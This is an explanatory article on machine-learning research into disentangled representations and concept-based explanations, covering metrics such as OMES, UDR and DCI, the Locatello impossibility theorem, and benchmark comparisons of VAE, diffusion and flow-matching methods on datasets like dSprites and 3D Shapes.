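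Two comparisons with an ideal table follow. The overlap score for a factor checks whether some dimension has an association of 1 with that factor and 0 with the others, which measures modularity. The multiple encoding score checks whether the factor has an association of 1 with some dimension and 0 with the other dimensions, which measures compactness. Each is 1 minus the average absolute difference from the ideal, and the experimenter takes either the maximum or the mean over dimensions. The choice matters, because with the mean even a perfect code falls short of 1: dimensions that correctly follow other factors pull it down. The final score is

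$$\mathrm{OMES} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\alpha\,\mathrm{OS}_k + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{MES}_k\right]$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 setting the weight on modularity. Dapueto and colleagues mostly used 0.5. If two positions are the only factors, the sum-and-difference code then gets 0.5 with the maximum, and a code with one position in each dimension gets 1.

The main practical advantage of OMES is that it gives results for single factors. Dapueto and colleagues applied it to beta-VAEs trained by others on Noisy-dSprites. The scores for the two positions kept rising as $\beta$ increased, while those for shape and orientation peaked near $\beta = 6$ and then fell as the reconstructions got worse. An average would have hidden this difference. Pairs that differ in one factor, such as neighbouring frames of a video, are also often easier to collect than pairs that share one.

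OMES accepts continuous codes, which Dapueto and colleagues count as an advantage. InfoMEC accepts them too. Hsu and colleagues define it for both continuous and quantised codes and used it on ordinary beta-VAEs, so Dapueto and colleagues' statement that it requires quantised codes is too strong. OMES also has difficulty with unlabelled variation. If the background noise differs between the two images of a pair, a dimension that follows the noise will have a low correlation whichever factor changes, and OMES will score it as encoding every factor.

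The OMES ranking of the trained models agreed closely with the MIG and DCI rankings but only mildly with the beta-VAE and FactorVAE rankings, even though OMES shares the latter two scores' method of intervening on a factor.

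## What have comparisons on these datasets established about disentanglement methods?

By 2018 researchers had proposed half a dozen variants of the VAE to improve disentanglement. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) tested six of them under identical conditions on dSprites and similar datasets. They also proved that no method can learn disentangled codes from every possible kind of unlabelled image, which helps explain their experimental results.

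### The impossibility theorem

The theorem concerns a learner that sees only separate, unlabelled images. Suppose two or more continuous factors are statistically independent, so that their joint density is a product, $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. Then there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ that turn the factors into new numbers $\hat z = f(z)$ with exactly the same distribution as the old ones, although every new number depends on every factor:

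$$\frac{\partial f_i(z)}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{almost everywhere, for all } i \text{ and } j$$

Two Gaussian factors are enough to see why. Let $z_1$ be a sprite's horizontal position and $z_2$ its size, both drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

$$\hat z_1 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad \hat z_2 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

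The joint density of the original pair is $\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-(z_1^2+z_2^2)/2}$, which depends only on the distance from the origin. A rotation leaves that distance unchanged, so $\hat z_1$ and $\hat z_2$ are also independent standard normal variables.

One drawing program takes a sprite's position and size as inputs. A second takes $\hat z_1$ and $\hat z_2$, rotates them back by 45 degrees and passes the result to the first. If both programs receive independent standard normal numbers, they produce the same images equally often, but each input of one program is a mixture of both inputs of the other. Moving the sprite from position 1 to position 2 while its size stays at 0 changes one input of the first program but both inputs of the second, each from 0.71 to 1.41. The images alone don't determine which program drew them, so a code learned only from the images must be entangled with respect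 to at least one of the two.

The construction also works when the factors aren't normally distributed. If position were uniformly distributed, for example, one could convert each factor to a normal variable by matching percentiles, rotate, and convert back. Any angle other than a multiple of 90 degrees works, so there are infinitely many such functions. Mathematicians had known since the 1990s that independent sources cannot be recovered from nonlinear mixtures alone. Locatello and colleagues say their new contribution is to explicitly construct a second set of factors that is completely entangled with the first.

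The theorem rules out success on arbitrary data, but a method can still succeed on a particular dataset if the method favours some solutions and the dataset's true factors are among them. For example, moving a sprite usually changes more pixels than resizing it, and a beta-VAE is sensitive to that difference. The theorem doesn't apply to learners that receive labels or know how some of the images are related. It also assumes factors with a continuous density, so strictly speaking it doesn't apply to the three shapes in dSprites.

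### Six methods under the same conditions

All six methods in the experiment train a VAE and push its latent dimensions towards independence. beta-VAE puts a larger weight on the KL penalty. AnnealedVAE, which follows the capacity idea of Burgess and colleagues, steers the KL divergence towards a target that rises during training. The other four penalise something narrower. Averaged over the dataset, the KL penalty splits into two parts:

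$$\mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\left[D_{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)\right] = I(x;z) + D_{KL}\left(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

Here $q(z)$ is the distribution of the codes of all images pooled together. The first part is the information that the code carries about the image. beta-VAE penalises this along with the rest, although a researcher presumably wants to keep it. FactorVAE and beta-TCVAE instead add a penalty on the *total correlation*, $D_{KL}(q(z)\,\|\,\prod_j q(z_j))$, which is zero when the latent dimensions are independent over the dataset. They estimate it differently. DIP-VAE-I pushes the covariance matrix of the code's means towards the identity matrix, and DIP-VAE-II does the same for the noisy code. The rotated code in the Gaussian example also has zero total correlation and an identity covariance matrix, so these penalties are the same for it as for the original code.

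Locatello and colleagues gave all six methods the same network, optimiser, batch size and number of latent dimensions (ten). They chose six penalty strengths for each method in advance and trained 50 models at each strength, changing only the random seed, which determines a run's starting weights and other chance events. This produced 1,800 models per dataset (6 methods × 6 strengths × 50 seeds), or 12,600 across the seven datasets of the 2019 study: dSprites, its three random variants, 3D Shapes, Cars3D and SmallNORB. They scored each model with six metrics: the beta-VAE and FactorVAE scores, MIG, DCI disentanglement, SAP and modularity. Their 2020 extension added camera recordings from MPI3D, bringing the total to 14,400 models, and a seventh metric, IRS.

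Chance had a large effect on the scores. On average, a model's method explained 37% of the variance in its score. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the researchers attribute the remaining 41% to the random seed. On Cars3D, a lucky run with a bad setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one. Some methods reached higher maximum scores on some datasets, but none was consistently best.

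A published comparison based on one or a few runs per method could therefore easily have ranked the methods by luck. The choice of method could still matter in other settings, since all six methods were closely related VAEs with the same architecture, and a different range of regularization strengths might have helped one of them.

As the penalty grew, the dimensions of the noisy code generally became less correlated, as intended, but the dimensions of the mean code, which researchers normally use as the representation, often became more correlated. DIP-VAE-I, which constrains the means directly, was the clearest exception. Noise can hide the correlation between means that vary very little. For example, if two perfectly correlated means each have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the encoder adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noisy values have a correlation of about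 0.01.

### Choosing a good model in advance

Disentanglement scores require labels, so someone with unlabelled data needs another way to choose settings and runs. Reconstruction error, KL divergence, the full VAE objective and total correlation can all be calculated without labels. Locatello and colleagues compared each of these with the disentanglement scores and found some correlations, but none consistent enough to use for selection.

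The alternative is to find the best method and settings on a dataset with known factors, then train a new model with them on the data of interest. Settings transferred well between dSprites and Color-dSprites, but not between the other datasets. For the 2020 extension, Locatello and colleagues repeated their test of chosen settings against a randomly picked model, this time on a different dataset from the one used to choose the settings. With the same metric, the chosen settings did at least as well in 59.6% of trials, compared with 81.9% when the dataset stayed the same. When both the metric and the dataset changed, the figure was 52.7%, barely better than chance. Even with good settings, results depend on the random seed, and scores on dSprites don't help predict which run on another dataset will turn out well.

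### Do disentangled codes need fewer labels?

A common argument for disentanglement is that it should let later tasks be learned from fewer examples. If one dimension holds an object's size, a classifier should need only a few examples to find that dimension. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the factors from each model's code, then divided the accuracy with 100 labelled examples by the accuracy with 10,000. A ratio near 1 means that the small sample was nearly as good as the large one.

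Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. The 2020 extension found a partial exception on 3D Shapes, where models with high MIG or DCI disentanglement did better with 100 examples when the classifier used boosted trees. The ratio can also mislead, because if a code supports only poor predictions, they get little worse when the sample shrinks. Locatello and colleagues explain the high ratios of some AnnealedVAE models on Scream-dSprites this way.

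Better disentanglement scores were correlated with higher accuracy on the dSprites variants and, to some degree, on 3D Shapes. It isn't clear that disentanglement was the cause, since some of the scores may partly measure how much information the code contains. The negative result on sample efficiency is also limited, because few of the models were well disentangled and predicting one factor at a time is a simple use of a code. Locatello and colleagues point to studies from 2019 in which disentanglement helped with abstract visual reasoning and fairness, which depend more on how the code is organised.

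Both the scores and the classifiers in this experiment relied on recorded factor values, so the researchers could not have run it on photographs. Two runs on CelebA with the same reconstruction error would have looked equally good, leaving no way to measure the effect of the random seed.

### Selection by agreement between runs

In *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019) responded with Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), a way to select models without labels. UDR assumes that disentangled codes resemble one another, while entangled codes differ from run to run. If several runs with different seeds produce the same latent dimensions, apart from their order and sign, those dimensions probably correspond to real factors. The assumption is plausible for VAEs because the way they add noise tends to align the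 latent axes with particular directions of change in the images.

To compute UDR, the experimenter trains many models, with several seeds at each setting, and compares each model with a sample of others that share its settings. For each pair, the experimenter records in a table $R$ how strongly each latent dimension of one model is related to each latent dimension of the other. In the preferred version, these strengths come from lasso regression, a linear regression that sets weak weights to zero. For every dimension that carries information, the experimenter squares its strongest relation and divides by the sum of all its relations. The pair's score is the average of these values over the informative dimensions of both models, and a model's UDR score is the median of its pair scores.

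Suppose both models have two informative dimensions. If the dimensions match one to one with strength 1, the pair scores 1. If one model's code is the other's rotated by 45 degrees, all four relations have a strength of about 0.71 and the pair scores 0.5/1.41 = 0.35.

Duan and colleagues tested UDR on 5,400 models, reusing the 2019 study's trained models for dSprites and 3D Shapes. UDR's ranking had an average correlation with the rankings from four label-based metrics of 0.54 when they compared models within one setting and 0.60 when they compared models across all settings. The four metrics had an average correlation of 0.67 with each other, so UDR agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed among themselves. On dSprites, five comparisons per model were enough for a correlation of 0.51 with the beta-VAE score, and 45 raised it to 0.61.

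UDR also predicted performance on two later tasks. Its correlation with fairness in a classification task was 0.8, compared with 0.72 for the label-based scores. Its correlation with a reinforcement-learning agent's data efficiency was 0.56. The agent needed about 66% fewer steps to reach a 90% success rate with the top-ranked code than with the bottom-ranked one. These results suggest that disentanglement can help on later tasks, but the correlations could also reflect other qualities of a good run.

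Runs of a method can agree with each other and still be wrong. If a method's inductive bias always led it to the same rotated axes, every run would agree and UDR would score all of them highly. Duan and colleagues list other limits. UDR cannot identify a single good model among many bad ones, because no other model resembles it. It often gives higher scores to models that learn only some of the factors, since these tend to separate them more cleanly. It also assumes factors with ordered values, and its justification applies only to VAEs. UDR therefore only partly solves the selection problem, and Duan and colleagues still needed datasets with known factors to show that it worked.

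### Learning from pairs of images

The other reply is to give the learner slightly more information. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, trained models on pairs of images that share some factor values but not all. Two nearby video frames are an example, since a robot arm may have turned at one joint while the light and the background stayed the same. Earlier methods of this kind required someone to record how the images in a group were related, but here the learner isn't told which factors changed or how many.

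Such pairs remove the ambiguity in the Gaussian example. If only the sprite's position differs between two images, only one number changes in the unrotated code, but both change in the rotated code. A model that must represent the difference by changing a single number can no longer use the rotated code.

Locatello and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the learner knows how many factors change, a model that reproduces the distribution of the pairs must recover each factor in its own dimension, up to the order of the dimensions and a rescaling of each. The proof assumes unlimited data, continuous factors and a smooth, invertible relation between factors and images. It also assumes that each factor has some chance of being the only one that stays the same within both of two randomly drawn pairs.

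The practical method, Ada-GVAE, estimates the number of changed factors anew for every pair. The encoder outputs a distribution for each latent dimension of each image, and the method calculates the KL divergence $\delta_i$ between the two images' distributions in dimension $i$. It places a threshold halfway between the largest and the smallest divergence:

$$\tau = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\max_i \delta_i + \min_i \delta_i\right)$$

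Dimensions below the threshold count as shared. With divergences of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 6.0, the threshold is 3.05 and only the last dimension counts as changed. The method replaces each shared dimension's two distributions with an average, so the pair can store only one value there, and then applies the ordinary beta-VAE objective to both images. The threshold is a rule of thumb that fails if every factor has changed, because it always treats at least one dimension as shared.

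The experiment covered more than 15,000 models and over a million downstream classifiers on five datasets, one of them made up of real images of a robot. Locatello and colleagues report that the pairs were enough to learn disentangled codes reliably, and that they could select good models without disentanglement scores. The codes were useful for abstract reasoning, for fairness and for prediction when the test data differed from the training data. The 2019 theorem does not rule this out, because it only covers separate images. But the five datasets also consist of separate images, so pairing images that share some factors requires the recorded settings. Ordinary video would supply pairs without those settings, but more than a few factors may change between frames.

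### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Later methods have returned to learning from separate, unlabelled images, but with diffusion or flow-matching models. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from an image step by step. A flow-matching model learns the velocity that carries random noise to an image along a path. In the simplest case, the path is the straight line $z_t = (1-t)z_0 + t z_1$ from noise $z_0$ to image $z_1$, and the velocity is $z_1 - z_0$. For disentanglement, researchers add an encoder that summarises the image in a small set of vectors, called tokens, which the diffusion or flow-matching model takes as additional input.

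*Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (Chi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) splits the predicted velocity into one component per token and penalises components that point in the same direction. The paper compares this method with earlier ones on Cars3D, 3D Shapes (usually called Shapes3D in recent papers) and MPI3D-toy, the simple rendering of MPI3D. The table gives the average scores. GAN stands for generative adversarial network, an older type of image generator, and DyGA is the method from *Disentangling Disentangled Representations*.

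| Method | Cars3D: FactorVAE score | Cars3D: DCI disentanglement | 3D Shapes: FactorVAE score | 3D Shapes: DCI disentanglement | MPI3D-toy: FactorVAE score | MPI3D-toy: DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE (VAE) | 0.906 | 0.161 | 0.840 | 0.611 | 0.152 | 0.240 |
| beta-TCVAE (VAE) | 0.855 | 0.140 | 0.873 | 0.613 | 0.179 | 0.237 |
| DAVA (VAE) | 0.940 | 0.230 | 0.820 | 0.780 | 0.410 | 0.300 |
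| ClosedForm (GAN) | 0.873 | 0.243 | 0.951 | 0.525 | 0.523 | 0.318 |
| DisDiff (diffusion) | 0.976 | 0.232 | 0.902 | 0.723 | 0.617 | 0.337 |
| EncDiff (diffusion) | 0.773 | 0.279 | 0.999 | 0.969 | 0.872 | 0.685 |
| DyGA (diffusion) | 0.941 | 0.414 | 1.000 | 0.938 | 0.930 | 0.627 |
| Chi and colleagues (flow matching) | 0.980 | 0.487 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.931 | 0.710 |

The best methods score close to the maximum on 3D Shapes, so the dataset is of little use for ranking them, though it can still reveal a bad method. Two methods have a perfect FactorVAE score. The best two DCI scores differ by 0.008, while each has a standard deviation of about 0.03 between runs.

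On Cars3D, FactorVAE scores are close to the maximum, but DCI disentanglement is still below 0.5. DCI is low partly because the same slight mixing of factors lowers the score more with three factors, as in Cars3D, than with seven. MPI3D-toy leaves more room for improvement on both scores, and the newer methods gained most there. The two oldest VAEs barely beat the FactorVAE score of about 0.14 that guessing would give with its seven factors. Their low scores make the improvement look large, but some of it may depend on how well the older methods' settings suited this dataset.

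The architecture appears to account for much of the gain. When Chi and colleagues removed their new penalty, DCI disentanglement on 3D Shapes fell from 0.977 to 0.946. When they kept the penalty but replaced cross-attention, the mechanism that lets each region of the image draw on particular tokens, it fell to 0.684. On MPI3D-toy, the score fell from 0.710 to 0.637 with the first change and to 0.440 with the second. The 2019 study varied the penalties but kept the architecture fixed, so it could not have detected an effect of architecture.

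Scores also depend on the number of tokens. On MPI3D-toy, DCI disentanglement rose from 0.282 with 5 tokens, too few for seven factors, to 0.649 with 10 and 0.757 with 30. Completeness fell from 0.609 with 10 tokens to 0.573 with 30, which suggests that the extra tokens partly duplicated factors. The gain in disentanglement may be inflated, because Joshi and colleagues found that this score rises with the size of the code even when the factors remain just as mixed.

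Chi and colleagues also repeated the label-efficiency test, using boosted trees and the same ratio of accuracy at 100 examples to accuracy at 10,000. On 3D Shapes, their method kept 89.0% of its accuracy, DyGA 86.3%, EncDiff 77.2% and DisDiff 73.2%. The methods with higher disentanglement mostly kept more, which matches the exception the 2020 study found on this dataset. The link was weaker on MPI3D-toy. EncDiff had the second-highest DCI disentanglement of the five methods but kept only 70.1%, about the same as DisDiff, which had the lowest disentanglement. Five methods are too few to settle whether disentanglement improves label efficiency, and they differ in many ways besides disentanglement.

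### Results from different protocols

The scores in the table can be compared with each other, but not with scores from papers that use a different code size, scoring procedure or set of runs. Chi and colleagues used 20 tokens and reduced large codes with PCA before scoring them. *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) uses the older protocol of ten latent dimensions, with ten seeds and six values of $\beta$ from 1 to 16.

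The same method can get very different scores on the same dataset. On Cars3D, FactorVAE scores 0.906 on the FactorVAE metric in the table above but 0.708 in *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026). Adding a sparsity penalty in that paper raises the score to 0.752, but raises DCI only from 0.135 to 0.144. On 3D Shapes, beta-TCVAE has a DCI score of 0.613 in the table and 0.42 in *From Core to Detail* (2026), which calculates DCI with a random forest on ten latent dimensions. These differences are larger than most of the improvements claimed for new methods.

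Relative improvements have a similar problem because they depend on which methods are compared. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) reports a FactorVAE score 8% higher and a DCI score 15.7% to 21.4% higher than the second-best method on 3D Shapes and MPI3D. DisDiff was the only diffusion model in that comparison, so the result doesn't show how the method would perform against EncDiff or DyGA.

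Results still vary with the random seed in newer models. Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning*, trained EncDiff's design on 3D Shapes with ten seeds. DCI disentanglement averaged 0.828 with a standard deviation of 0.099, well below the 0.969 in the table. They also followed 25 runs of a smaller diffusion model through training. All the runs ended with similar reconstructions, but some improved their reconstructions early and ended with less disentangled codes, while others improved more gradually on both measures. A likely reason is that the generator has shortcut connections that carry fine detail past the tokens, so it can learn to rebuild images without organising the code. They tried several changes, including starting with the shortcuts almost closed and gradually widening the range of noise levels during training.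 One modified version averaged 0.926, with a standard deviation of 0.043. As with the VAEs of 2019, researchers needed the known factors to identify which runs had gone well.

The newer models also get conflicting scores from metrics that used to agree on VAEs. In the ten EncDiff runs, DCI disentanglement was 0.828 but MIG was only 0.218. A result in *From Core to Detail* can explain such a gap. Its model, an entropy-ordered flow, spreads each hue in 3D Shapes evenly over two latent dimensions, which is a natural way to represent a circular quantity. MIG penalizes this, and the model scores below three VAEs on that metric. On DCI, the model scores highest at one of its settings, with 0.52.

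## How do the same datasets test concept-based explanations?

A concept-based explanation accounts for a network's output using properties that people already have words for, such as "heart-shaped" or "striped", and ties each property to something inside the network. Disentanglement methods, by contrast, have to find the factors without being given their names. With photographs, a researcher who concludes that a classifier relied on stripes usually has no independent record to check this against. With a controlled-factor dataset, the researcher can test such an explanation by defining the classes with a rule and changing one concept while leaving the rest of the image alone.

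Concept methods differ mainly in where the concepts come from. A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts named concepts from the image, then predicts the final label from those concepts alone. *Concept vectors* and *linear probes* are used on a network that is already trained. They use labelled examples to look for a direction in its activations (the numbers that a layer computes for an image) that corresponds to a concept. A *sparse autoencoder* learns a large set of directions without labels, and people name them afterwards. Only a few of these directions are active for any one image.

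### Concept and disentanglement methods on the same images

Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Disentanglement All You Need?*, compared concept-based and disentanglement methods on dSprites and 3D Shapes. The concept-based methods were a bottleneck model and CME, which uses boosted trees to predict concepts from the hidden layers of a trained classifier. The disentanglement method was a VAE, closely related to Ada-GVAE, that learns from pairs of images differing in a few factors. Boosted trees then predicted the factors from its representation. To keep training manageable, the researchers thinned the grids of factor values, leaving 36,864 images from dSprites and 14,000 from 3D Shapes.

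Neither the bottleneck model nor the VAE predicted the concepts with an average accuracy above 60% until almost 40% of the training images were labelled. Guessing would average about 15% over the five factors that vary in the thinned dSprites. The bottleneck model did better than the VAE with the same number of labels, as one would expect, since it is trained directly to predict the concepts.

CME needs far fewer labels, but it depends on what the classifier has learned. On dSprites, Kazhdan and colleagues trained classifiers on three tasks. The first was to name the shape, the second was to tell hearts from other shapes, and the third was to identify sprites that were either hearts or in the upper half of the size range, but not both. With 500 labelled images, about 1% of the annotations, CME predicted the final answer well on all three tasks, but its accuracy on the concepts fell from each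 task to the next.

A classifier that only has to recognise hearts doesn't need to distinguish squares from ellipses, so its hidden layers may contain little information about that difference for CME to extract. In that case, the low accuracy correctly reflects what the network encodes. The comparison across tasks supports this interpretation, because the images and the extraction method stayed the same.

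The VAE had a different weakness, which was that it learned some concepts less well when another was *loud*. Kazhdan and colleagues call a concept loud if changing it alters the pixels a lot. To vary how loud position was, they built two subsets of dSprites, each with four horizontal and four vertical positions, spaced ten steps apart in one subset and adjacent in the other. When the positions were far apart, the VAE learned shape, size and orientation much less well, while the bottleneck model's results changed little. A bottleneck model learns from labels, and a label counts the same however many pixels the concept changes. The VAE's result fits the 2018 experiment in which position appeared before shape.

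### Unwanted information in concept codes

A bottleneck model can predict every concept correctly and still pass on more than the concepts. The risk is greatest when its two parts, the concept predictor $g$ and the label predictor $f$, train together to minimise

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}_y\left(f(g(x_i)), y_i\right) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_c\left(g(x_i), c_i\right)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_y$ is the error on the final label and $\mathcal{L}_c$ the error on the concepts. If the label depends on something outside the list of concepts, the model can lower the first term by smuggling that information through the concept outputs.

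Suppose a model predicts the concepts "heart" and "large". It gives large hearts a heart probability of 0.97, small hearts 0.91, large squares 0.09 and small squares 0.03. These probabilities all round to the correct yes or no, but their exact values also reveal the size. If the label predictor uses the heart probability to infer size, a user who corrects the "large" output by hand may not change the final prediction as expected.

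Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, call this extra information an impurity and propose two scores for it. For the *oracle impurity score* (OIS), the experimenter trains a small network to predict the true value of concept $j$ from the code for concept $i$, for every pair of the $k$ concepts. The results go into a table $\pi(\hat c, c)$. Each entry is an AUC, which measures how well a predictor separates yes from no, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. A second table, $\pi(c, c)$, holds the same results for predictions from the true concept labels. The score is the scaled difference between the tables:

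$$\mathrm{OIS} = \frac{2}{k}\left\|\pi(\hat c, c) - \pi(c, c)\right\|_F$$

The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the example, if the two concepts are independent and the "large" output is clean, only one entry differs between the tables. The heart code predicts size with an AUC of 1, while the true heart label would give 0.5. With $k = 2$, the OIS is 0.5.

Subtracting the second table matters when the concepts are related. If most hearts in a dataset are large, even a perfect heart label helps predict size. The OIS doesn't penalize the model for this, but most disentanglement metrics would. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue against using those metrics for concept codes for this reason, and because the metrics assume one number per concept.

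They tested their scores on versions of dSprites and 3D Shapes with one yes-or-no concept per factor and adjustable dependence between concepts. They compared bottleneck models, methods that discover concepts from task labels, and VAEs, running each with five seeds. They conclude that concept labels alone may not be enough to produce pure codes. Accuracy does not show whether codes are pure. In a smaller demonstration with three independent concepts, two bottleneck models had the same concept and task accuracy, but one model's concept outputs were much more correlated with each other.

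The second score, the *niche impurity score* (NIS), detects concepts that are spread over several codes. The experimenter sets aside every code whose correlation with a concept exceeds a threshold $\beta$, uses the AUC to measure how well the remaining codes predict that concept, and averages the AUC over all concepts and over thresholds from 0 to 1. A value near 0.5 should mean that the remaining codes contain no information about the concepts.

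*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) found that NIS tended to be lower where more unwanted information leaked, across the pairs of models it examined, and it calls the score unsuitable for measuring leakage. The formula may be partly responsible. For example, a code might separate hearts from other shapes perfectly but have a correlation of only 0.8 with the yes-or-no label. For thresholds above 0.8, the heart code counts among the remaining codes and predicts hearts perfectly. The concept then contributes 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 to the score, although nothing has leaked.

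Both scores compare predictions with true values, so neither can detect a model that gets the right answer from the wrong object. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) trained models of different depths on images of two objects. Both scores indicated clean concept codes for all the models, but the three-layer and seven-layer models differed widely in how much changes elsewhere in the image altered the prediction for a concept. Detecting this problem requires altering one part of the image at a time, which is much easier when a program draws the image. Researchers still use both scores, for example in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026).

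### Concept vectors

To find a concept vector for "striped", a researcher collects images with stripes and a random set of other images, runs both through a trained network and records the activations at one layer. The researcher then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations. The concept vector $v$ is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. The researcher usually then runs a test called TCAV, which calculates for each image of a class, such as zebras, whether a tiny step along $v$ would raise the network's score for that class. The TCAV score is the share of images for which it would, and comparing it with the scores for random vectors shows whether it is higher than expected by chance.

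The vector may stand for more than its label, and the score may differ from what the network uses. Neither problem is visible in the score itself. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) examines both with a synthetic dataset called Elements. Each image contains several objects, each defined by its colour, brightness, size, shape, texture, texture shift and coordinates. Unlike dSprites, which is a fixed grid, Elements lets researchers choose which combinations occur in training, what rule assigns an image to a class, and which images serve as examples of a concept. If they define a class by its stripes, they know in advance that a sound test should find that stripes matter.

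*Explaining Explainability: Understanding Concept Activation Vectors* rejects three assumptions that users of concept vectors tend to make. The first is that vectors for the same concept in different layers are equivalent. A step along one can affect the output differently from a step along the other, so a TCAV result describes only one layer. The second is that a vector represents only the concept it is labelled with. A vector for "striped" may also point partly towards "red", and the TCAV score for stripes then includes the network's response to red. The third is that a vector doesn't depend on location. When all the examples had stripes on the left, the resulting vectors represented "stripes on the left".

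The same problems occur outside synthetic images. In a skin-cancer classifier, Nicolson and colleagues found that entangled concept vectors made the explanations uninterpretable, and that using different random comparison images could substantially change what a vector meant. They recommend checking several layers and measuring how similar the vectors for different concepts are. They also use location-dependent vectors to test whether a network treats a concept the same way wherever it appears.

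### Linear probes and untrained networks

A linear probe is a regression that predicts a factor from a network's activations. Its score, here called forward $R^2$, is the share of the factor's variance that it predicts on new images. Researchers often take a high score as evidence that the network represents the factor as a direction. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue, for two reasons, that a high score alone does not justify this inference (*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*).

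A factor can be easy to read from a representation and still make up very little of it. For example, a network might have 100 outputs of equal variance, where two hold a sprite's horizontal and vertical positions and the other 98 hold unrelated quantities. A probe would recover both positions perfectly, but they would account for only 2% of the variance.

A probe can also succeed on a network that has learned nothing. A network with random weights computes hundreds of different nonlinear functions of the image. The probe can use any weighted sum of them, and with enough functions, such a sum can approximate almost any quantity that varies smoothly with the image. Kutluozen and colleagues prove a version of this in which the number of random functions needed grows in proportion to the number of factors and shrinks as the allowed error increases.

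Their main remedy is to run the regression backwards as well. If $f(x)$ is the list of activations for image $x$ and $z(x)$ the list of factor values, then

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left\|f(x) - W z(x) - \mu\right\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\left\|f(x) - \mathbb{E}f\right\|^2}$$

where $W$ and $\mu$ give the best linear prediction of the activations from the factors. In the example with 100 outputs, forward $R^2$ is 1 and reverse $R^2$ is 0.02. With $r$ independent factor values, reverse $R^2$ cannot exceed the share of the variance that lies in the $r$ strongest directions of the activations, so they also report it as a fraction of this ceiling.

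A simulation with two factors shows why both forward and reverse $R^2$ are useful. Forward $R^2$ was 1.00 for every network with 1,024 hidden units, trained or not. Reverse $R^2$ was about 0.2 for random weights, 0.78 after ordinary training to report the factors, and 0.99 when training also penalised large weights.

Kutluozen and colleagues then tested two widely used image networks: Meta's DINOv3, which learns from images without labels, and OpenAI's CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. They used 20,000 images from each of dSprites, 3D Shapes, the realistic rendering of MPI3D, and CelebA. For comparison, they also tested copies of the networks with random initial weights. On the controlled datasets, they represented circular factors such as hue by a sine and a cosine, and left categories such as shape out of the main test. On CelebA, they used the 40 attributes in place of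 the factors. The table uses each network's summary output.

| Images | Network | Forward $R^2$: trained | Forward $R^2$: untrained | Reverse $R^2$ as share of ceiling: trained | Reverse $R^2$ as share of ceiling: untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | DINOv3 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.74 |
| dSprites | CLIP | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 3D Shapes | DINOv3 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
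| 3D Shapes | CLIP | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| MPI3D, realistic rendering | DINOv3 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| MPI3D, realistic rendering | CLIP | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| CelebA | DINOv3 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| CelebA | CLIP | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.11 |

On 3D Shapes, DINOv3 reaches a forward $R^2$ of 0.96, but the untrained copy does equally well, and a probe on the raw pixels, shrunk to 32 × 32, reaches 0.998. The high score is therefore weak evidence that DINOv3 has learned the factors. On dSprites, the raw pixels also do better (0.50) than either trained network. Part of the shortfall from a perfect score on dSprites is unavoidable, because a square looks almost the same after a quarter turn and an ellipse after a half turn, so their images hardly reveal the recorded angle. MPI3D is the only one of the three datasets where both trained networks beat the raw pixels,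 which reach 0.64.

Reverse $R^2$ doesn't fix the comparison on these datasets. On dSprites and 3D Shapes, the factors account for far more of the variance in the untrained DINOv3's representation than in the trained one's. Kutluozen and colleagues explain that position, size and colour account for much of the pixel variance in a picture of one object on a plain background, so a random network whose representation stays close to its input scores well without training. Raw pixels reach 94% of their ceiling on 3D Shapes. A high value therefore doesn't show that a network learned the factors, although a low value does show that they don't dominate its representation.

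The result also depends on how the factors are encoded. For DINOv3 on 3D Shapes, the trained network's raw reverse $R^2$ is 0.56 below the untrained one's when hue is encoded as a sine and a cosine, but 0.08 above it when hue is encoded as a number from 0 to 1. In two of the six pairings of network and controlled dataset, the encoding determines whether the trained or untrained version scores higher.

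The results are clearer on the photographs in CelebA, where both trained networks lead by a wide margin, forwards and in reverse. The forward gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because Kutluozen and colleagues set the strength of the probe's penalty on large weights in advance for CelebA. On another dataset, that choice had halved the untrained DINOv3's forward $R^2$, from 0.66 to 0.33. The reverse figures hardly changed there, so the reverse comparison on CelebA is more reliable. Even so, the attributes take up at most about a third of the share they could have.

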